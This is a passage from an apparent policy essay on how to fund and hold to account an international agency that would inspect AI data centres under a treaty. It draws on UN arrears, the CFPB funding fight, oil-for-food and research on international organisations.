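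At an AI agency, the most valuable vote might be the one on inspections. Under *Article III*, a government that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the 15-member Executive Council decides by majority whether to approve it. A government that couldn't vote on its rival's inspections until it paid its arrears would have a strong reason to pay. The penalties should come in stages, with interest on arrears first, then loss of the vote in the full membership, and then loss of the council vote. A great power that lost both votes at once might decide it had nothing to gain by staying.

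Penalties for late payment should never reduce inspections of the government that owes the money, because it could then escape scrutiny by not paying.

The treaty should forbid the agency from refunding money it never received. If the United States and China stopped paying and the agency had no reserve, a refund rule like the UN's old one would cost it two thirds of its income by the second year, although the two countries together owe only 42 per cent of the dues.

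The UN's reform shows how to write a better rule for unspent money. Its controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, explained in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that the UN will now work out how much of that money resulted from a lack of cash, keep that part and return the rest. An AI treaty could make the UN's trial rule permanent and go further, sending all unspent money to the reserve until it is full.

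Members should also ban earmarks on inspections. If a government offered $20 million to inspect data centres in a rival country, an agency short of cash would find it hard to refuse. The inspections might be justified, but the donor would have chosen the target. Governments could still give money for research or training, or put unrestricted money into a common pool that the agency could use for inspections it chose itself.

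A firm ban on earmarks is safer than discouraging them. Daugirdas describes how the UN's environment programme published a scale suggesting what each member should give, hoping for more donors and fewer conditions. The scale worked at first and then less well. The ban would also have to cover gifts in kind, such as free computing power or software for analysing chips, since an inspectorate that relied on one government's tools would find it hard to operate without that government.

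Governments should not pay inspectors' salaries either. The hidden listening equipment in Iraq showed what can go wrong when inspectors have another employer at home, and AI companies would be as tempting a source of specialists as intelligence services. The agency would have to compete for these specialists, and hiring 100 of them at $500,000 a year each would take a tenth of its budget. Like UNMOVIC, it would also start more slowly than an agency that borrowed experts. A possible compromise is to let governments lend people to train inspectors but not to inspect.

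Steady funding would make this rule easier to keep, because the agency could offer long contracts. Daugirdas cites Andrés Muñoz Mosquera, a legal adviser at NATO, who argued that temporary staff may stay loyal to an organisation's purpose but lose their loyalty to the organisation itself. Such staff may not try to protect it from a gift that will cause harm only years later.

The head of the agency also needs some protection. Daugirdas points out that Ban Ki-moon explained his decision about Saudi Arabia, and Gro Harlem Brundtland criticised China over SARS, in the last months of their terms. By then, neither had much more to ask of governments. The draft treaty on the book's website gives the director-general a four-year term that the Executive Council can renew once. A single longer term would remove the need to please the governments that vote on renewal. Two cases are not much evidence,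 but the change would cost nothing.

### What a great power could still do

These rules all concern money, and a great power has other ways to defy an enforcer. It could leave the treaty, as North Korea did after it expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. It could stay in and refuse entry to inspectors, as Iran has done, and a full reserve would not get them in. A government that controlled the supply of chips could also cut off countries that supported a ruling against it.

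This objection is strong. The United States delayed the shipping emissions charge by threatening other IMO members, not the IMO's budget. A threat to withhold chips could work in the same way on the 15 governments that decide whether to inspect an American data centre, and no funding rule would protect their votes.

Funding rules still matter. Many of the interruptions on record, such as the chemical weapons inspectors' pause and the delay to the UN's Congo inquiry, were not reprisals for a finding. Deposits and a reserve would have prevented much of this damage without anyone having to stand up to a great power.

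They would also help when a great power dislikes one ruling but wants to keep the treaty. Paying late is an easy way to protest, because a government can do it quietly, blame its budget process, and keep its seat and most of its influence. If withholding money had no effect on the authority for two years but lost the government its vote after six months, the government would have to choose between accepting the ruling and doing something more drastic. Refusing entry to inspectors would be public and would look like an admission of guilt. Leaving the treaty would release its rival from obligations towards it and end its own right to request inspections there. The United States might accept an unwelcome ruling about one company to keep inspectors in Chinese data centres, and China might do the same to keep them in American ones.

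This depends on how much each government wants the other inspected. If either thought it was winning the race to build more powerful AI and its rival could not catch up, it would have little reason to stay, and the funding rules would make little difference to its choice.

Even then, the remaining members might want the agency to continue. It could monitor their own data centres, keep its trained inspectors together, and publish what it learned from satellites and chip sales about the country that had left. If the United States withdrew, its deposit would cover its share for two years. After that, the other members' dues would have to rise by 11 per cent if the American share had been capped at 10 per cent, compared with 28 per cent if it had been 22 per cent.

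## Should anyone be able to cut off the enforcer's money?

Deposits and reserves would keep a world AI enforcer working when a government refused to pay, whether the government was punishing an honest ruling or resisting an abusive one. An agency that could enter data centres and stop research might favour one country's companies, leak trade secrets, forbid harmless work or keep inspecting after the danger had passed. Member states would have few peaceful ways to restrain it, and one of the oldest is to cut its budget.

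### The argument from accountability

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, call an organisation accountable when others have a recognised right to hold it to a standard, judge whether it has met the standard, and punish it if it has not. They list seven ways this happens in world politics. The last column below applies their list to an AI enforcer.

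| Kind of accountability | Who can punish | The punishment | Would it restrain an AI enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | Blocked careers | Junior staff, but not the head |
| Supervisory | Member states | Narrower powers, or a new head | Yes, if members can agree |
| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller budget | It depends on the funding design |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower powers to prison | Only if the treaty gives a court that power |
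| Market | Investors and customers | Lost business, or dearer loans | Hardly, since nobody chooses to buy its inspections |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Lost cooperation | Hardly, since it would have few peers |
| Reputational | The public and other bodies | Lost prestige | Weakly, since it would keep many findings secret |

Several of these checks would not apply to an AI enforcer, which makes the fiscal one more valuable. Grant and Keohane's example of fiscal accountability is withholding UN dues, and they note that the same mechanism gave the English Parliament its power in the seventeenth century.

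The English precedent supports only part of the case for withholding. Parliament restrained the king by voting as a body on his taxes, but a rich subject who refused on his own to pay was breaking the law. Withholding dues also fits badly with Grant and Keohane's definition, which requires both sides to accept that the punisher has the right to punish. UN members have never agreed that one of them may stop paying. A vote by all members to cut a budget fits the definition much better.

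Deposits and a reserve would make the agency more financially independent, but members acting together could still shrink it, so most of the fiscal check would remain. Only a full endowment would remove that power, and the need for accountability is a strong argument against one.

Brett Schaefer's defence of withholding contributions suggests an argument for letting individual members refuse to pay. If a majority used the agency against a minority, a vote of all members would not help the minority, but refusing to pay might. But this protects only minorities that pay a lot. Grant and Keohane argue that each kind of accountability empowers different actors, and that small, poor countries usually lack the means to hold anyone to account.

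### Do international staffs grow when nobody watches the bill?

Public choice economists, who assume that officials pursue their own interests much as other people do, expect international organisations to expand unless their funders stop them. Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2007) tested this in *Staff growth in international organizations*, using data on 27 organisations between 1950 and 2001. Staff grew by an average of 3.2 per cent a year and membership by 2.5 per cent. They reason that each new member reduces the others' shares of the bill, so each government gains less from looking for waste and must persuade more governments to act on it.

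An earlier version, *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (2003), reports that staff growth slowed from 4.6 per cent a year before 1985 to 1.2 per cent afterwards. It attributes most of the slowdown to the United States, which cut its payments to several UN bodies from 1986 and withdrew from others. Only three organisations in the sample grew faster after 1985. Two of them, WIPO and the Bank for International Settlements, are funded mainly by their own income, from patent fees and banking respectively. This fits the theory's prediction for bodies whose funding no government can cut off, though WIPO also had many more patent applications to process.

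The evidence for the theory is fragile. Most of the statistical results disappear once the analysis accounts for a general upward trend in staff numbers. More staff may also reflect more work, and the researchers had only rough measures of each organisation's tasks. A study of eight organisations, *More control-less agency slack?*, found that weak government control does not necessarily lead officials to act against governments' wishes, and that strong control does not necessarily prevent it.

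Still, by this reasoning, the 10 per cent ceiling on any member's dues makes the agency safer from its largest payer but also gives that payer less reason to check the agency's accounts. If the imaginary $500 million agency wasted $50 million a year, the United States would save $11 million by ending the waste under the UN's 22 per cent ceiling, but only $5 million under the 10 per cent ceiling.

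### Are freer organisations better?

The political scientist Lall argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) that governments are a greater danger to international organisations than the organisations' own staff. He writes that governments create an organisation for a common purpose and later find reasons to bend it to their own ends. If he is right, organisations that governments leave alone should do better.

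He took ratings of 53 organisations from reviews by the governments of Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and combined them into a score between 0 and 1. He then surveyed the heads of all 53 and scored each organisation's autonomy from 0 to 6, with up to a point for each of the following:

- staff propose policies;
- staff draft the budget;
- staff set the agenda of the governing body;
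- the governing body decides by majority instead of unanimity;
- a large share of contributions comes from sources other than states;
- a large share of income comes from the organisation's own earnings.

Each extra point of autonomy was associated with a performance score about 0.11 higher. Lall also scored the autonomy each organisation had under its written rules, and found no reliable link between that score and performance.

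Some of the causation could run the other way, because governments may leave successful organisations alone. Lall tried to rule that out with an instrumental variable, the technique Heinzel and colleagues used on aid projects. His instrument was the technical difficulty of an organisation's work, which makes it harder for governments to interfere, and he got similar results. The test fails if technical work also improves performance directly, and Lall accepts that he cannot check this.

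We can learn little about money in particular from Lall's result, because only two of the six parts of the index concern income, and they measure where it comes from, not whether a government could stop it. Lall also compares two food agencies. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has assessed contributions and, on paper, considerable freedom, but governments control its agenda and it scores poorly. The World Food Programme, which delivers food aid, depends on gifts that donors can stop at any time. Yet it scores well, and during the Cold War its staff pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite American opposition. Lall credits its expert staff and strong partners outside government.

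Most of the organisations in Lall's sample work in fields such as development, health and relief. An aid agency that escapes governments' control can waste money, but an AI enforcer that escaped it could close a laboratory. Lall's finding is a good reason to doubt that governments' control generally improves performance, but a weaker reason to give up control over a body with coercive powers.

### An American regulator with its own source of money

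Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police banks and lenders. To protect it from the industry's allies in Congress, the law exempted it from the yearly budget vote. The bureau's director decides how much it needs, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, pays.

A trade association of payday lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution, which lets the government spend only money that Congress has appropriated. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law counts as an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for spending it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that Congress had given up its power to hold the bureau accountable through the bureau's budget.

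In February 2025 the bureau's own acting director, Russell Vought, whom President Trump had appointed, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve. The administration also tried to lay off about 90 per cent of the staff, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), a statement from one of the officials who later sued. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half.

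In November 2025 government lawyers found a way to cut the funding to zero. The law tells the Federal Reserve to pay from its "combined earnings", which the lawyers read as profit after interest costs. By that measure the Federal Reserve was making a loss. Vought adopted their reading and stopped asking for money.

Three federal judges rejected that reading, in December 2025 and in March and September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, they read "earnings" as all revenue, before any costs. The September ruling added that a director has a duty to request the money the bureau needs, and that refusing usurped Congress's power over spending. Vought had by then requested money under protest, and the bureau has not appealed. Another Trump appointee, Mark Paoletta, is running it until the Senate votes on a permanent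 director.

The bureau regained its funding but not its former level of work. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, a critical newsletter article from December 2026, reports congressional auditors' findings that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its continuing examinations and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. Staff fell from 1,748 to 1,069 between January 2025 and July 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report* summarises the bureau's own report to Congress, which lists one new public enforcement action in the year to June 2026 and 16 earlier orders that the bureau ended. The bureau describes this as a change of priorities.

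Protected funding thus kept the CFPB running but did not make it independent, because the president chooses its director and can fire them at will. Democrats in Congress have proposed permanently guaranteeing the bureau's funding. National Law Review's *Maxine Waters' Blueprint for the House Financial Services Committee*, written after Democrats won the House in November 2026, describes such a bill as unlikely to become law. Even if it became law, it would not stop another director from closing cases.

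An AI treaty can avoid part of this problem by paying the agency automatically, so that its head cannot cut off its funding by not requesting it. The treaty should also define any investment income precisely, since the legal fight over the CFPB's funding was about the meaning of one word. The harder problem is that the US government obeyed the court orders to fund the CFPB, but a state might not obey an international court. The Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping even after the world's highest court told it to.

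### The UN programme that paid for itself out of Iraqi oil

The oil-for-food programme let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food and medicine. The UN kept 2.2 per cent of the proceeds for administration, about $1.4 billion in all. A separate share paid the weapons inspectors. The administrative money did not pass through the regular budget, so members' budget committees had few chances to question it.

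In 2004, an Iraqi newspaper published a list of people said to have received oil allocations from Saddam Hussein. The UN then appointed an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. In its final report, in October 2005, the inquiry found that more than 2,200 companies had paid Iraq about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks. The inquiry also concluded that the programme's head, Benon Sevan, had taken almost $150,000 from a company for which he had obtained oil, but he denied it.

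Volcker's committee found that the UN had too few internal auditors for a programme of that size, and that the auditors relied on the programme's managers for part of their funding. The managers could therefore limit the scrutiny of their own work. Secure money made that possible, because the programme did not have to satisfy anyone outside it before more arrived. The committee did not find that staff had systematically misspent the 2.2 per cent.

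But governments on the Security Council had plenty of power over the programme. They had to renew it about every 180 days, and a committee of Council members could block any contract. American and British officials delayed billions of dollars' worth of goods that might have had military uses, but paid little attention to the inflated prices that Iraq used to collect kickbacks. Iraq earned far more, about $11 billion, by smuggling oil outside the programme, partly to neighbours in a trade that Council members knew about and tolerated. Giving those governments control of the administrative budget as well would probably have changed little.

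Members did later use their budget power to try to force management reforms. In December 2005, under American pressure, the General Assembly released only $950 million of the UN's next two-year budget, enough for about six months. It also agreed to create an independent audit committee. In June 2006 it lifted the spending limit, although members still disagreed about much of the reform. Supporters of the limit got less than they wanted, but the limit came from a vote of all members, and no government had to break its duty to pay.

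### Budgets fixed for several years

Members could set the enforcer's budget for, say, five years. This would prevent a majority from cutting the budget soon after a ruling to punish the enforcer, and the fixed total would also keep the staff from growing every year. Members could still pay late, so the enforcer would also need deposits from them.

A five-year budget would shift the danger of pressure over funding to the year of renewal. The European Union fixes its spending for seven years at a time, and every member government must agree. In November 2020 Hungary and Poland blocked the 2021–2027 plan over a rule that linked EU money to the rule of law, and they won assurances that delayed the rule's use. If renewing the enforcer's budget required consensus, any payer willing to hold out would gain influence, however small it was. If a majority could decide instead, the largest contributors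 would lose influence.

### Cuts that need a large majority

Requiring two thirds of members to approve any budget cut would protect the agency from a narrow coalition. In an organisation with the UN's 193 members, 65 governments could then block a cut. The 65 smallest payers together owe well under 1 per cent of the UN's budget, so the rule would greatly strengthen members that pay almost nothing. It would not stop the budget from growing unless increases also needed a large majority.

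Members could require that two thirds of governments, and governments that pay two thirds of the dues, approve any increase or cut in the budget. On a scale like the UN's, the United States and China would together owe 42 per cent and could block any change. Neither could block one alone, but the United States could with Japan and Germany. If no member paid more than 10 per cent, the United States and China could not block a change even together. The rule would tend to keep the budget where it was, which would suit an agency with steady work but could leave it short of money if the number of data centres doubled. Members could reduce that problem by letting the inspection budget rise automatically with the number of chips the agency counted.

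Such rules offer no protection if members ignore them. The FAO's constitution calls for a two-thirds vote on the size of the budget, but Lall found that members nearly always decide by consensus, which gives every government a veto.

### Cuts that spare inspections

Members could protect the money for inspections and rulings, and allow cuts only to the rest of the budget. A government that wanted fewer inspections would then gain nothing by cutting the budget.

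The cuts would fall instead on training and help for poorer members, who might press the agency to give in to the large payer so they could get their money back. Large payers would then have indirect leverage in place of direct leverage. The rule would also protect the most dangerous part of the agency, because inspectors are best placed to steal secrets or harass a company. The treaty could therefore let members cut the inspection budget, but only after an independent court or auditor had found serious misconduct.

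### Independent audit

Auditors can uncover fraud, waste and favouritism in hiring without giving any payer a way to stop the agency's work. Volcker's findings suggest that the agency's managers should not control the auditors' pay. Members could reserve 1 per cent of the budget for audit ($5 million a year in this example) and choose the auditors themselves.

Financial auditors would not notice if inspectors were lenient with one country. The trial in Gujarat suggests having a separate team repeat a random sample of inspections without warning. This would help small payers most, because they are least able to check the agency's findings themselves. The second team would also see commercial and military secrets, so governments would argue about its members' nationalities as fiercely as about the inspectors'.

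### An expiry date

An agency that ends after a fixed term unless its members renew it cannot easily outlive its purpose, as UNMOVIC did in its last four years. Each renewal date would also give members a chance to change powers that had proved too broad or too narrow.

Who benefits depends on what happens when members disagree. If the agency closes unless members renew it, whoever can block renewal gains the most, as Russia did when it vetoed renewal of the joint panel on chemical attacks in Syria. If the agency continues unless members vote to close it, those who want it closed must gather the votes, and a large payer cannot end it alone. Oil-for-food also expired unless renewed, and its short terms gave Iraq and the Council's members repeated chances to bargain while the kickbacks continued.

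An expiry date would also affect behaviour before it arrived. Inspectors would look for other jobs, and companies might buy chips, hoping the limits would lapse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, although some countries without nuclear weapons had wanted shorter terms, to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. An AI treaty could apply the expiry date only to particular limits, such as the largest permitted training run, and let inspections continue.

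### Stopping an agency that has gone wrong

All of these rules work slowly. An abusive agency could use its deposits and reserve to keep operating for up to four years after its largest payers stopped paying. To stop it sooner, members could allow the same double majority, two thirds of governments and two thirds of dues, to freeze the deposits and reserve immediately.

The power to freeze the agency's money would work best with the 10 per cent ceiling on dues. The agency might come to serve the United States and China against everyone else, by approving their projects and closing their competitors'. On the UN's scale, the two governments could block a freeze by voting together. Under the 10 per cent ceiling, the other members would pay a large enough share of the dues to pass the freeze without them.
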